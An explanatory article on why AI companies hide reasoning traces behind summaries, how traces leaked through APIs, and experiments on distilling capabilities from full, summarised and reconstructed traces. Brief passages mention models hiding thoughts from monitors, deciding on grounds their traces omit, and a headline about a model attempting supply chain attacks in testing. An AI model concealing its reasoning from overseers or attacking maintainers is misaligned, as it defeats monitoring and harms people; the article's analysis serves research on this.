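# Hidden reasoning traces: whether showing only summaries protects an AI model's capabilities, and how APIs leaked the traces

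## What reasoning traces are and why companies hide them

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out its work on a problem before it answers. This written work is called its reasoning trace, or chain of thought. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which make some of the most capable reasoning models, hide the trace from users and instead show them a reasoning summary, a short account of what the trace contains. One of several reasons they give is that a rival could use the traces to train a competing model cheaply. It is doubtful how well hiding the traces prevents this, especially since 2026, when outsiders recovered hidden traces through all three companies' APIs (the interfaces that other companies' software uses to send requests to a model and receive its replies).

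### What a trace contains

A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. A model that answers immediately has to get a hard problem right on the first attempt, so a reasoning model writes a draft first. *Thinking*, part of Anthropic's developer documentation, describes how a model restates the question, tries approaches, checks intermediate results and drops the approaches that fail, then uses this work to write its answer.

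Take an invented case. A shop sells pencils only in packs of 4 and packs of 7. What is the largest number of pencils that a customer cannot buy exactly? A trace might read:

> Packs of 4 and 7. Try 13: not a multiple of 4, and 13 − 7 = 6 isn't either. So 13 is impossible. Is it the largest? 14 works, 15 = 8 + 7, 16 works. 17: not a multiple of 4, 17 − 7 = 10 no, 17 − 14 = 3 no. So 17 is impossible too, and 13 was the wrong answer. 18 = 14 + 4, 19 = 12 + 7, 20 works, 21 works. That's four in a row, and adding packs of 4 reaches everything above. So 17.

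A summary of the same work might read:

> I'm testing which totals the two pack sizes can make, then checking that every total above the largest gap is possible.

The answer would be "17", perhaps with a line of explanation. The summary gives the plan but leaves out the wrong guess at 13 and the check that exposed it. It also leaves out the only step that takes insight, which is noticing that if four totals in a row are possible, every higher total is too.

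Real traces are much longer, ranging from a few hundred tokens to tens of thousands, according to OpenAI's developer documentation. In *How to Steal Reasoning Without Reasoning Traces*, Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov (2026) measured traces from DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that shows its reasoning in full. The traces averaged about 6,130 tokens, and another model's summaries of them averaged 432, about a fourteenth of the length. The researchers could not see the traces of OpenAI's GPT-5 mini, but they used the token counts its API reports to estimate that about 3,200 tokens of reasoning became a summary of about 690. By that estimate, OpenAI's summaries were longer relative to the traces than the ones the researchers generated.

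### How a model learns to reason, and how another can copy it

Models learn to reason like this largely through reinforcement learning, in which a model tries tasks and training rewards it for good results. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) reported that o1, the company's first reasoning model, had learned in this way to notice its mistakes, split hard steps into easier ones and change approach when stuck. On the 2024 AIME, a competition exam for strong American high-school students, o1 solved an average of 74% of the problems with one attempt at each, while OpenAI's earlier model GPT-4o solved 12%. o1's accuracy rose with both the amount of reinforcement learning and the time it spent thinking about each question.

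Supervised fine-tuning is a simpler form of further training in which the model learns to reproduce example texts. If another model wrote the examples, the procedure is called distillation. The model that wrote them is the teacher, and the model that learns from them is the student. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes the usual process, in which a developer asks the teacher many questions from some field and then fine-tunes the student on the replies.

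Distillation is legitimate in itself, and companies use it to turn their own large models into small ones that run on a phone or cost less to serve. *Adversarial Distillation*, an issue brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for developers of the most capable models, separates this authorized use from adversarial distillation, in which someone trains on the outputs of a company's model without the company's permission, usually to build a competing model. The copier has only the text the teacher model returns, with no access to its internal workings. How capable the student model becomes depends partly on how much of that text the copier can collect and how much computing power it has for training.

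How much a student model learns also depends on what the text contains. Learning to reproduce "17" teaches it very little beyond one fact about pencils, while learning to reproduce the trace gives it practice in testing a guess, finding it wrong and looking for a reason to stop searching. For this reason, the Frontier Model Forum calls traces a prime target for adversarial distillation. Traces record habits that the teacher's developer paid to instill through reinforcement learning, and a copier with enough traces may be able to avoid much of that expense.

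### How concealment became normal

OpenAI hid its traces from the start. When it released a preview of o1 on September 12, 2024, it published a handful of full traces as examples but announced that it had "decided not to show the raw chains of thought to users", who would instead see a summary written by a model. OpenAI acknowledged that this had disadvantages and said it had tried to partly make up for them by teaching o1 to repeat any useful ideas from the trace in its answer.

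For some months, other developers showed their models' reasoning. Google released its first reasoning model, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, in December 2024. The model generates its "thinking process" as part of its response, according to Google's documentation, which the programmer Simon Willison quoted in *Gemini 2.0 Flash “Thinking mode”* (2024) the day it was released. Google later brought the model to its consumer app and, in *Access the latest 2.0 experimental models in the Gemini app*, promoted the visible reasoning as a way for users to see what the model had assumed and why it answered as it did.

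Then in January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released DeepSeek-R1, a model that showed its full traces and that anyone could download. It outscored o1 on the 2024 AIME, 79.8% to 74.4%, according to *Gemini Thinks Faster*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI.

This put OpenAI in an awkward position, because a free competitor of similar strength now showed the reasoning that OpenAI withheld. In February 2025, OpenAI gave users of its newer model o3-mini a more detailed account of the reasoning but still hid the raw trace. TechTalks' *OpenAI reveals o3’s reasoning process to bridge gap with DeepSeek-R1* (2025) attributed the change to pressure from R1. In eWeek's *OpenAI’s o3-mini Model Reveals More of Its Thought Process Behind Responses*, an OpenAI representative explained that a processing step simplifies the account, removes unsafe passages and translates it into the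 user's language.

Anthropic went further and released Claude 3.7 Sonnet on February 24, 2025 with the trace visible "in raw form". In *Claude's extended thinking* (2025), it argued that this would help users understand and check the answers. It also noted that its researchers had caught possible deception by comparing a model's reasoning with its output. But Anthropic called the visible trace a research preview, and in the model's system card (the technical report that accompanies a release) it kept the option of handling the trace differently in later models.

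Google and Anthropic both began replacing raw reasoning traces with summaries in the same week of May 2025. Google introduced its "thought summaries" on May 20 at its annual developer conference, and its *Gemini 2.5* presented them as a gain in transparency. They were a gain for API customers, because the API had not returned raw traces for some months. But in AI Studio, Google's web tool for developers, the summaries replaced full traces that people had been using daily. Developers objected in a thread on Google's forum titled *Massive Regression*, mostly because they could no longer see where the model had misunderstood them. VentureBeat's *Google’s Gemini transparency cut leaves enterprise developers debugging blind* identifies the author of Google's main reply as Logan Kilpatrick, a senior product manager at Google DeepMind. He agreed that raw traces were clearly valuable and said that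 Google could explore bringing them back to AI Studio.

Two days after Google's change, Anthropic released Claude 4, which also summarized its reasoning. The company told reporters that it wanted "to preserve visibility for users while better securing our models", according to Axios' *Anthropic unveils the latest Claudes with claim to AI coding crown* (2025). At first the change seemed minor. A smaller model condensed only the long traces, about 5% of the total according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude 4*, and the rest were short enough to show in full. Customers who needed the raw text could ask the sales department for it.

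By November 2026, companies showed much less of their models' reasoning. According to Anthropic's documentation from that month, the visible text is never the raw trace, and no display setting returns it. Anthropic's newer models return a summary only if the developer asks for one, and several of them may refuse if asked to write their reasoning in the answer instead. OpenAI also returns summaries only to developers who opt in, and for its latest models it may first require them to verify their organization. Google offers summaries of what its documentation calls the model's raw thoughts.

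### The reasons the companies gave

OpenAI has been the most direct about competition. In 2024 it named "competitive advantage" as one of the factors behind its decision to hide the traces, along with user experience and the wish to monitor them. A few months later, its chief product officer, Kevin Weil, wrote in a Reddit discussion quoted by eWeek that "showing all chain of thought leads to competitive distillation". He conceded that at least the heaviest users wanted to see it.

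Anthropic justifies its summaries more vaguely, as "preventing misuse". Willison recorded the phrase in Anthropic's documentation on the day Claude 4 was released, and it is still there. It most naturally refers to distillation, but it would also cover jailbreaks, which are ways of talking a model out of its safety training. In February 2025, Anthropic had worried that people would study visible traces to devise better jailbreaks.

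Google at first gave no competitive reason for hiding the traces. Kilpatrick defended the change in the consumer app in *Massive Regression*, saying that very few people read the traces there, so a summary made for a better product. One participant in the thread doubted that this was the whole story and guessed that Google wanted to keep rivals from training on the traces. Nine months later, Google Threat Intelligence Group described unauthorized distillation as intellectual property theft and included Gemini's traces in what Google protects from it. This doesn't establish Google's motive in May 2025, but it makes the guess considerably more plausible.

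Preventing copies can also be justified on safety grounds. The Frontier Model Forum warns that a student model may learn a teacher model's skill at, say, writing code for cyberattacks without learning much of its tendency to refuse misuse. If so, the public has an interest in preventing copies, as the company does. But both the safety and commercial reasons for hiding traces assume that a copier without them ends up with a noticeably less capable model.

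Companies also hide traces to keep harmful content out of view. A model may consider dangerous material before giving a harmless answer, and a reader of the trace would see it. Even when Anthropic showed Claude 3.7 Sonnet's traces, it encrypted the passages most likely to do harm, on subjects such as child safety, cyberattacks and dangerous weapons. The model could still use those passages, but the user saw a notice that the rest of the trace was unavailable. Zhang and colleagues point out that a trace may also reveal private content, such as confidential instructions from the business that deployed the model, unpublished safety rules, or personal information from the context. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic mentioned privacy when it announced its summaries.

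OpenAI wanted to be able to monitor the trace. A company might, for example, read traces for signs that a model is trying to manipulate its users. This check is useful only if the model writes down the reasoning it is really using. If training also rewarded traces that look polite and compliant, the model might learn to write such traces whatever it was doing, and the check would find nothing. OpenAI concluded that it could not train "any policy compliance or user preferences onto the chain of thought". Without that training, a trace may contain things that the company would not want its product to say in public, so OpenAI hid it from users.

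Anthropic accepted the first part of this reasoning but still published its traces for three months. It too had left the trace of Claude 3.7 Sonnet without the training that gives Claude its usual character, and it warned users that they would come across wrong and half-baked thoughts. A company can therefore publish unpolished traces if it is willing to accept some embarrassment. Anthropic did see a possible danger in publishing them, though it called this much more speculative. A model that learned during training that its thoughts would be displayed might start to hide some of them. Anthropic also reported that models very often decide on grounds that their traces never mention, which limits what monitoring can establish, whether or not users see the traces.

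These reasons require different degrees of secrecy. For a tidier product, it is enough to show a summary by default, and it does not matter if a user finds the full text. Monitoring requires traces that training has not altered, and an occasional leak does little to change that. Keeping weapons advice out of view requires a reliable filter on a small share of passages. Preventing copying requires far more secrecy, because the adversary is a patient, paying customer who has ordinary access and can use traces in bulk.

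### The argument for hiding traces, in three premises

The claim that concealment protects a model's capabilities comes down to a comparison between two copiers with the same budget. One sees the teacher's full traces and the other sees only answers and summaries. Concealment works to the extent that the second ends up with a clearly weaker student. For that to happen, three things have to be true:

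1. The full trace teaches a copier much more than answers and summaries do.
2. The copier cannot rebuild the missing part from what the company shows.
3. The hidden trace stays hidden.

All three are matters of degree, and may hold for one kind of student or task and not another. But the argument needs all three to hold at once, and each fails in a different way.

If the first premise is false, a copier can train on the answers alone and lose little. Hiding the traces then deprives honest users of them and gives the company almost no protection. The company would have to guard the answers instead, for instance by watching for customers who collect them on a large scale. This is much harder than withholding traces, because the answers are what the company sells.

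The second premise is easy to read too strictly, because a copier can use any text that leads from the question to the answer, provided a student learns about as much from it as from the teacher's actual words. The teacher may have reasoned quite differently. Zhang and colleagues define the copier's aim this way. If such substitutes are cheap and good, concealment adds a step and a cost to copying without preventing it, and its value depends on how large that cost is. A company might still think a delay of some months is worth having.

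If the third premise fails and traces leak, the copier needs no substitute, and the more a trace teaches, the more useful the leak is to the copier. The premise is also less secure than the word "hidden" suggests, because Anthropic and OpenAI both send the full trace in encrypted form to the customer's software, which returns it with the next request. Traces therefore leave the companies' servers every day, and their secrecy depends on how the surrounding system handles them when they return. A company can fix a flaw in that system once someone reports it, but any traces a copier has already collected remain just as useful for training.

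## How much more a student model learns from full traces than from summaries

The first premise is that full traces teach a student model much more than answers and summaries do. To test this, researchers fine-tune one copy of a student on a teacher's traces and another copy on summaries of them, then give both the same exam. OpenAI ran such a test in 2026, and two outside groups ran variants of it. Full traces usually produced the better student, but the size of the gap varied widely with the student, the task, how long the student could reason during the exam, and whether it went through reinforcement learning after imitating the teacher.

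### Why a trace is a denser lesson

In supervised fine-tuning, the student goes through an example one token at a time. At each point it assigns a probability to every token that could come next, and training then raises the probability of the token the teacher actually wrote. For an example with tokens x₁ to xₙ, training reduces the quantity

loss = −[log p(x₁) + log p(x₂) + … + log p(xₙ)]

where each p is the probability the student gave to that token after seeing the question and everything before it. Every token adds a term, so every token is a small lesson.

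In the pencil problem, the answer "17" supplies one or two terms, while the trace supplies more than a hundred, including those from the passage where the teacher reconsiders its guess of 13 and then rejects it. The summary supplies fewer terms than the trace, and none from that passage.

A trace also breaks one hard prediction into many easier ones. Predicting 17 directly from the question is hard, but 17 is almost the only sensible continuation once the trace includes the fact that four totals in a row are possible.

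Reinforcement learning gives a student much less information than imitation does, because the student usually finds out only whether its final answer was right. *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that one attempt yields on the order of one bit of information, while one imitated example yields tens to thousands. In the experiments, copiers with traces had a smaller and less consistent advantage over those without them than the enormous one this estimate implies.

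### A measure of what summaries give away

Comparing the two students' scores directly can mislead, because the student could already solve some problems before it saw any of the teacher's text. A fairer measure counts only the improvement:

share given away = (score with summaries − score of the untrained student) ÷ (score with full traces − score of the untrained student)

"Untrained" here means only that the student has not learned from this teacher. It is already a working language model.

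In an invented example, an untrained student model solves 20% of the problems on an exam, one trained on summaries solves 44%, and one trained on full traces solves 60%. The traces added 40 percentage points and the summaries added 24, so the summaries provided 24/40, or 60%, of the benefit of full traces. Hiding the traces withheld the other 40%. Hiding them works very well against this copier if the summaries' share is near zero, and achieves almost nothing if it is near 100%.

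Dividing 44 by 60 would give 73%, which is too high because the 44 includes skill the student had before it trained on the summaries. When the untrained score is missing, this ratio still gives an upper limit on the true share, as long as full traces produce the best student.

If the copier adds reinforcement learning, the baseline should be a student that went through the same reinforcement learning without any of the teacher's text. Otherwise, what the student learned through its own practice is counted as a gain from the teacher. The share also means little when full traces add only a point or two, because ordinary noise in the scores could then change it to almost any value.

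### OpenAI's experiment

OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*, published on November 20, 2026, mainly describes the company's defenses but also reports an experiment on what they protect. The figures below come from a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの「推論」抜き取り対策を公表* (2026).

The teacher was a GPT-6 Astra-class model, one of OpenAI's most capable. OpenAI had it do programming and defensive cybersecurity work, then trained two students from the same starting model, one on the summaries that users can see and the other on the full traces. Both students then went through light reinforcement learning and took two tests of cyber skill, SEC-bench Pro and ExploitBench, which measures how far a model can get in exploiting known weaknesses in browsers and similar software. OpenAI also varied the reasoning budget, the amount of text a student may write while it works, up to about 520,000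 tokens by a weighted count.

| Test | Stage | Reasoning budget | Summaries | Full traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | before reinforcement learning | largest | 13.9% | 20.3% |
| ExploitBench | after | largest | 26.2% | 36.0% |
| ExploitBench | after | about 16,000 tokens | 18.0% | 13.6% |
| SEC-bench Pro | before reinforcement learning | largest | 1.5% | 13.3% |
| SEC-bench Pro | after | largest | 30.6% | 38.4% |

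At the largest budget, the student with full traces scored higher on both tests, before and after reinforcement learning. OpenAI concluded that protecting traces limits the transfer of capabilities. It also warned that, although the teacher had done only authorized, defensive work, large numbers of such traces could still teach a student skills that reach well beyond the original tasks. O’Shei (2026), in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*, likewise considers dual-use skills, such as offensive security, the company's main justification for protecting traces.

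日本時事新聞 gives no score for the starting student, so we can't compute the share of the benefit that the summaries gave away, but the cruder ratio sets an upper limit. After reinforcement learning, the summaries gave away at most 73% of the benefit on ExploitBench and at most 80% on SEC-bench Pro, so hiding the traces withheld at least a fifth of it on each test.

The true share could be far lower. Suppose the starting student, given the same light reinforcement learning and nothing from the teacher, would have scored 25% on ExploitBench. Then the summaries would have added 1.2 points and the traces 11, and the share would be 11%. The missing baseline matters most on SEC-bench Pro, where reinforcement learning lifted the summary-trained student from 1.5% to 30.6%. Some of that rise may have depended on what the student learned from the summaries, or nearly all of it may have come from the student's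 own practice.

Reinforcement learning narrowed the gap from 11.8 points to 7.8 on SEC-bench Pro but widened it from 6.4 to 9.8 on ExploitBench. A copier therefore cannot count on later training to make up for missing traces, and a company that compares students straight after distillation may overestimate or underestimate how much hiding the traces protects its model.

The most surprising result is that the summary-trained student did better on ExploitBench when limited to about 16,000 tokens, scoring 18.0% to the full-trace student's 13.6%. Raising the limit to the largest budget added 8.2 points to the summary-trained student's score and 22.4 points to the full-trace student's. A plausible explanation is that full traces teach a student to work at length, which helps only if it has enough tokens to finish. If so, a rival that wants a cheap, quick model might lose nothing by using summaries,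 but one that wants the highest possible score would lose a lot.

OpenAI has an interest in finding that traces are valuable, though it did report the reversal, which weakens its case. A larger limitation is that all the results come from one starting student. OpenAI plans further checks with other students and training procedures. The student trained on full traces was also far from a copy of the teacher. It scored 36%, while GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on the public version of ExploitBench, according to Gooding in *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, though the test conditions may have differed.

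### Shortened traces from open models

Outsiders can run the same comparison on models that show their reasoning. In *Compress-Distill*, Griot, Scotti and Abraham (2026) collected about 280,000 correct traces from each of two of these models, Alibaba's Qwen3.5-397B and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, to use as teachers. Two other models then shortened every trace, on average to between 9% and 21% of its original length. Commercial summaries are probably in or near that range, since Zhang and colleagues' estimate for GPT-5 mini works out to about 22%.

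The researchers fine-tuned four students, ranging from 0.8 billion to 20 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and tested them on questions in mathematics, science, medicine and common sense. They compared full and shortened traces in 14 setups across the four students, two teachers and two fine-tuning methods. In every setup, the student trained on full traces scored higher than the one trained on the better of the two shortened versions, by 2.2 to 8.3 percentage points.

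They also trained three of the students on bare final answers. With the lighter method of fine-tuning, which adjusts only a small set of added parameters, and the Qwen teacher's traces, the scores were:

| Student | Answers only | Better shortened version | Full traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5, 0.8 billion parameters | 39.0% | 50.6% | 52.8% |
| Llama-3.1, 8 billion | 59.0% | 62.1% | 65.7% |
| Qwen3.5, 9 billion | 78.1% | 83.0% | 86.2% |

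Measured against the answer-only student instead of the untrained one, the shortened traces produced 84%, 46% and 60% of the full traces' gain. These figures differ from the share defined above because they exclude what the student learned from the answers themselves. They suggest that a short account of the reasoning can provide half or more of a full trace's advantage over a bare answer.

That figure is probably too high for commercial summaries, for two reasons. Griot and colleagues told the shortening models to keep the essential logical steps and key insights, while a company writes summaries for readers and can leave out whatever it likes. Also, most of the questions were multiple choice or had short answers, so many may not have needed long reasoning. Commercial answers, on the other hand, often include an explanation, which gives a copier more to start with than a letter or number.

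The researchers also tested whether the shortened traces worked only because they were short. They cut full traces off at the length of the shortest rewritten version and trained students on the fragments. The smaller students mostly did worse when trained on the fragments than on the rewritten traces, although the fragments were often easier to predict during training. The number of tokens therefore matters less than the amount of usable reasoning in them, and a good summary contains more usable reasoning than an equally long piece of the original.

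Full traces had a drawback in testing that fits OpenAI's reversal. Students trained on them wrote 3 to 19 times as much with the Qwen teacher, and they hit the 8,192-token limit on 0.6% to 15.4% of the questions. Among students with 8 or 9 billion parameters, those trained on shortened traces hit the limit on no more than 1%. The full-trace students still scored higher overall, so writing at length must have helped more often than it hurt in these tests, though it might not have under a tighter limit.

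### What a student can learn without any teacher

A copier who cannot get traces can use reinforcement learning instead, which needs only problems with checkable answers and a lot of computing power. If that works as well as training on traces, the traces are worth little to that copier, even if they contain a lot of information.

Until recently, the evidence seemed to favor training small models on traces. By 2023, several groups had found that a small model picks up some of a large model's reasoning by training on the large model's written steps. *Fine-Tuning Small Reasoning Models for Quantum Field Theory* (2026) recounts that DeepSeek fine-tuned smaller models on DeepSeek-R1's long traces in 2025, and that a 14-billion-parameter student outperformed QwQ-32B-Preview, a reasoning model more than twice its size. Another 2025 project, s1, also taught a model to reason by fine-tuning it on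 traces. *Reinforcement Learning Teachers of Test Time Scaling* (2025) summed up the prevailing view that distilling traces was cheaper and notably more effective for small models than reinforcement learning.

Javaheri and colleagues compared the two methods on the same mathematics questions with eight students, and reinforcement learning alone beat traces alone for seven of them. For the five smallest they also tried traces followed by reinforcement learning, which did best of all. The scores are averages over three mathematics tests:

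| Student | Untrained | Reinforcement learning only | Full traces only | Full traces, then reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 24.3% | 40.3% | 35.8% | 41.6% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 34.5% | 64.6% | 61.1% | 65.1% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 64.5% | 72.6% | 71.6% | 73.1% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 2.2% | 24.3% | 19.8% | 30.5% |
| Gemma-2B | 10.6% | 14.7% | 13.5% | 21.5% |

Compared with reinforcement learning alone, the traces added about one point or less for the Qwen students and more than six points for the Llama and Gemma students. In further tests, Qwen2.5 students reached the same performance whether or not they had seen a teacher's traces first. Models in that family are known to improve during reinforcement learning even when the rewards have little to do with correctness, so they may be a poor guide to other students. The traces gave them almost no benefit that a summary could have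 passed on.

The explanation turns on the difference between solving a problem reliably and being able to solve it at all. Researchers measure the second with pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

Suppose a student model has no chance of solving a certain problem. Reinforcement learning cannot help, because there is no success to reinforce. If learning from traces raises that chance to 1%, a test with one attempt per problem would barely show the change, but the chance of at least one success in 128 attempts is about 72%. Reinforcement learning can then make those successes more frequent.

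Javaheri and colleagues sampled 256 answers to every question and found that reinforcement learning did more for accuracy on a single attempt, while training on traces did more for pass@k at high k, the chance that at least one of many attempts is correct. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) had reached a similar conclusion. In that study, a student of DeepSeek-R1 could solve problems beyond the limits of its base model, while models trained with reinforcement learning stayed within those limits.

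There is a mathematical reason to expect this. D(p‖q), the average of log(p/q) over texts drawn from p, is a standard measure of how badly q imitates p. Fine-tuning on a teacher's traces reduces, on average, D(teacher‖student). This becomes very large if the student gives almost no probability to something the teacher writes, so the student spreads its probability over all the teacher's approaches, including some it cannot yet carry out. As a result, it solves more kinds of problem but makes more mistakes. A common form of reinforcement learning instead reduces D(student‖ideal), where the ideal is an imaginary teacher that strongly favors correct answers. This penalizes the student for writing wrong answers but hardly at all for ignoring some of the right ones, so the student concentrates on whatever already works. Javaheri and colleagues prove both formal statements but regard this explanation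 of the pass@k results as speculative.

Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the only student that did better with traces alone than with reinforcement learning, illustrates the same limit. It scored 84.7% after learning from traces and 79.3% after reinforcement learning. Before training, it often wrote computer code as part of its reasoning and then made up the code's output. Reinforcement learning strengthened this behavior because it often led to the right answer. The teacher's traces contained no code, so the student stopped doing this when it learned to imitate them.

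Reinforcement learning does not always work as well as training on traces, though. Among models with 32 billion parameters, one trained on DeepSeek-R1's traces averaged 91.4% on the three tests. A state-of-the-art reinforcement-learning run reached 93.6%, but another reached only 85.1%, possibly because its questions were too easy. Developers therefore have good reason to want the traces unless they can do reinforcement learning well enough to match a student of R1 on school and competition mathematics.

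The choice of questions also affects distillation. When the researchers used s1's question set to generate traces from their own teacher, a student with 7 billion parameters improved from 70.0% to 79.6%. The smallest student, tested on grade-school problems, did not improve, scoring 35.6% before training on the traces and 35.0% after.

### Summaries after reinforcement learning

Javaheri and colleagues also trained the Llama-3.2-3B student directly on summaries of an open teacher's reasoning. The summaries gave each step and the key results in ordinary language but left out the full derivations. The student improved at first, but after reinforcement learning it did no better than a student that had never seen the teacher's work, while the student trained on full traces kept its lead. The share given away was therefore close to zero, which is the clearest support for the first premise in any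 of these experiments. This result applies only to a copier who uses the summaries as they are, because the student learned far more when the same researchers first expanded the summaries into substitute traces.

Their work also suggests that hidden traces do not always teach a student more than openly available ones. They had obtained real traces from GPT-5 mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6 through one of the API flaws found in 2026. After reinforcement learning, the Llama student averaged 28.8% with GPT-5 mini's traces, 29.1% with Claude's, and 30.5% with those of the open teacher, a 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model that anyone could reproduce. A copier therefore did not need the hidden traces for this student and these questions.

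That comparison probably understates what a serious rival would gain. The questions were easy for Claude, and its median trace was only 175 tokens long, which leaves little room for false starts and corrections. When the researchers had Claude reason at maximum effort, the median rose to 430 tokens and the student did slightly better. Companies worry about rivals training far larger students on traces many times longer, from problems that no free model can solve. Larger students may also learn more from such traces. *Fine-Tuning Small Reasoning Models for Quantum Field Theory* reviews research which found that weak students learn best from coarse reasoning and strong ones can use finer detail.

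The premise is harder to defend for agents, which carry out long tasks by issuing one command after another. In *CoT-Proxy*, Kopiczko, Blankevoort and Asano (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter student on an open teacher's actions alone. The student's success rate on AppWorld, a test in which agents operate everyday apps, rose from 7% to 18%. Adding short summaries of the teacher's reasoning raised it to 35%. Trained on the visible outputs and summaries of GPT-5.6 Luna, a closed OpenAI model, the same student reached 48% on AppWorld and went from 3% to 28% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs.

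These gains give the numerator of the fraction but not the denominator, so they do not show how much more a student would have learned from Luna's full traces. The gains are still large, which may be due to the kind of work involved. When an agent tries a command, gets an error and tries another, both the mistake and the correction are visible, whereas in the pencil problem both would have been in the hidden trace.

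## What answers and summaries still give away

The second premise is that a copier cannot rebuild the missing reasoning from what the company shows. Two research groups tested this in 2026 by having a model write substitute traces and training student models on them. Both found that a small student model can learn a good deal from substitutes, and one found them as good as real traces for competition mathematics. In OpenAI's experiment, full traces kept a clear advantage over summaries, which seems to contradict these findings.

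### A useful trace instead of the original

Trace inversion means producing a likely reasoning trace from only the question, the answer and, where there is one, the summary. The name suggests decoding, but nobody can recover the exact words of a hidden trace this way, because many different traces lead to the same answer. The model that writes the substitute, called an inverter, looks for a text with a high value of

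P(trace | question, answer, summary)

which is the probability of that trace given everything the copier can see. This is much easier than solving the problem, where the model has to find a good trace from the question alone.

In the pencil problem, the copier sees the answer, 17, and a summary that mentions checking every total above the largest gap. A competent writer can use these to show that 17 is impossible, that packs can make 18, 19, 20 and 21, and that adding packs of 4 gives every higher total. The writer never has to find 17. The resulting trace is sound, but it lacks the teacher's wrong guess at 13.

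An inverter draws on the output of the target, the model that the copier wants to imitate, and on what it has learned about reasoning from other models' public traces. If most of a substitute's value comes from the public traces, the copier is really imitating a public model, and the target's owner has lost little.

### How closely substitutes match real traces

Zhang and colleagues first used DeepSeek-R1 as the target. Its traces are public, so the researchers could withhold them from the inverter and then compare them with the inverter's output. They built one inverter using R1's own traces on other questions, and another using traces from a much weaker model with 1.5 billion parameters. The second inverter is closer to what a real copier could build, since the target would normally be better than any model whose traces the copier can get.

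The strong inverter's traces averaged 5,767 tokens and the weak inverter's 4,972, compared with about 6,130 for the real ones. To measure overlap, the researchers combined precision (the share of the substitute's tokens that also occur in the real trace) and recall (the share of the real trace's tokens that occur in the substitute) into a single score:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

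On a scale of 0 to 100, the strong inverter scored 58 and the weak one 53. When the researchers simply asked an ordinary model for a trace, it wrote fewer than 1,000 tokens and scored 35.

These scores are less impressive than they look, because F1 ignores word order and any two accounts of the same problem will share its numbers, symbols and common words. The paper also reports that the weak inverter achieved "81% token recovery", but this figure seems to compare only the lengths, since 4,972 is 81% of 6,130.

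A stricter measure, ROUGE-L, looks for the longest sequence of words that appears in the same order in both texts, with gaps allowed. The inverters scored 29 and 25 out of 100 on this measure. Lu, Tsai and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Thoughts Are Not Secret*, used it to compare pairs of traces that one open model wrote for the same questions under different instructions, and found scores of roughly 33 to 38. The two experiments used different models, so the comparison is loose, but an inverted trace probably resembles the original less than a second trace from the target model would.

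### What students learned from the substitutes

The first version of Zhang and colleagues' paper, from March 2026, used GPT-5 mini as its commercial target. A Qwen2.5 student with 7 billion parameters scored 77.6% on MATH500, a set of competition mathematics problems, after training on inverted traces, and 56.8% after training on GPT-5 mini's answers and summaries. On JEEBench, which contains physics, chemistry and mathematics questions from India's engineering entrance exam, the scores were 42.3% and 11.7%, respectively.

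A later version of the paper replaced GPT-5 mini with GPT-5.4 mini. The student now scored 76.0% on MATH500 and 43.7% on JEEBench, compared with 68.4% and 27.6% for a student trained on the answers alone. The gains look smaller than before mainly because the comparison is now with this answers-only student, which did far better than one trained on answers and summaries together.

The scores below come from the later version. Public traces from either R1 ("strong") or the 1.5-billion-parameter model ("weak") helped build the inverter.

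| What the student trained on | Qwen, MATH500 | Qwen, JEEBench | Llama, MATH500 | Llama, JEEBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 71.2% | 28.3% | 42.1% | 16.6% |
| GPT-5.4 mini's answers | 68.4% | 27.6% | 13.0% | 6.3% |
| Its answers and summaries | 19.8% | 1.6% | 16.4% | 5.5% |
| Inverted traces, strong | 76.0% | 43.7% | 52.4% | 19.9% |
| R1's own traces | 72.2% | 43.7% | 59.6% | 23.8% |
| Inverted traces, weak | 73.2% | 31.6% | 48.3% | 16.8% |
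| The weak model's own traces | 63.2% | 19.7% | 48.8% | 11.3% |

The Qwen student scored 71.2% on MATH500 before any training. Training on bare answers lowered its score, and training on answers with summaries lowered it much further. Lu and colleagues saw a similar drop, from 71.0% to about 25% on MATH500, when they trained a similar student on another model's answers. A student that imitates short replies probably learns to skip its own reasoning steps. Training on inverted traces raised the untrained student's score by 4.8 points on MATH500 and 15.4 on JEEBench. The reported gain is larger because it is measured against students that got worse when trained without those traces.

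The gains did not extend to programming. On LiveCodeBench, a test of writing code, the Qwen student scored 28.9% both before and after training on the strong inverter's traces, while the Llama student fell from 13.1% to 10.0%. Training on R1's real traces also lowered the Llama student's score, so the use of substitute traces does not fully explain the drop. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the reasoning style in the traces is suited to mathematics and that their format does not match the one the test requires.

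### How much of the gain came from the target

Anyone can download R1's traces, so a copier could train a student directly on them. The Qwen student trained this way scored 72.2% on MATH500 and 43.7% on JEEBench. By comparison, training on the traces that the strong inverter produced from GPT-5.4 mini's answers and summaries added 3.8 points on one test and nothing on the other. The Llama student did worse with the inverted traces than with R1's own. In this experiment, most of the students' gains could have come from R1 alone.

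But GPT-5.4 mini was a poor target for this purpose. R1 is free and just as good at these subjects, so a company has no reason to copy GPT-5.4 mini. R1 scores 91.6% on MATH500 and 87.1% on JEEBench, and GPT-5.4 mini scores 91.4% and 85.1%.

The weak inverter is a fairer test. Training on the 1.5-billion-parameter model's own traces lowered the Qwen student's scores to 63.2% and 19.7%. When the researchers used those traces only to build an inverter and then applied it to GPT-5.4 mini's output, the student scored 73.2% and 31.6%. GPT-5.4 mini must have supplied much of that 10-to-12-point difference, though some of its contribution may have been just correct answers, which a copier could get from an answer key. The gain over the untrained student was only 2 to 3 points.

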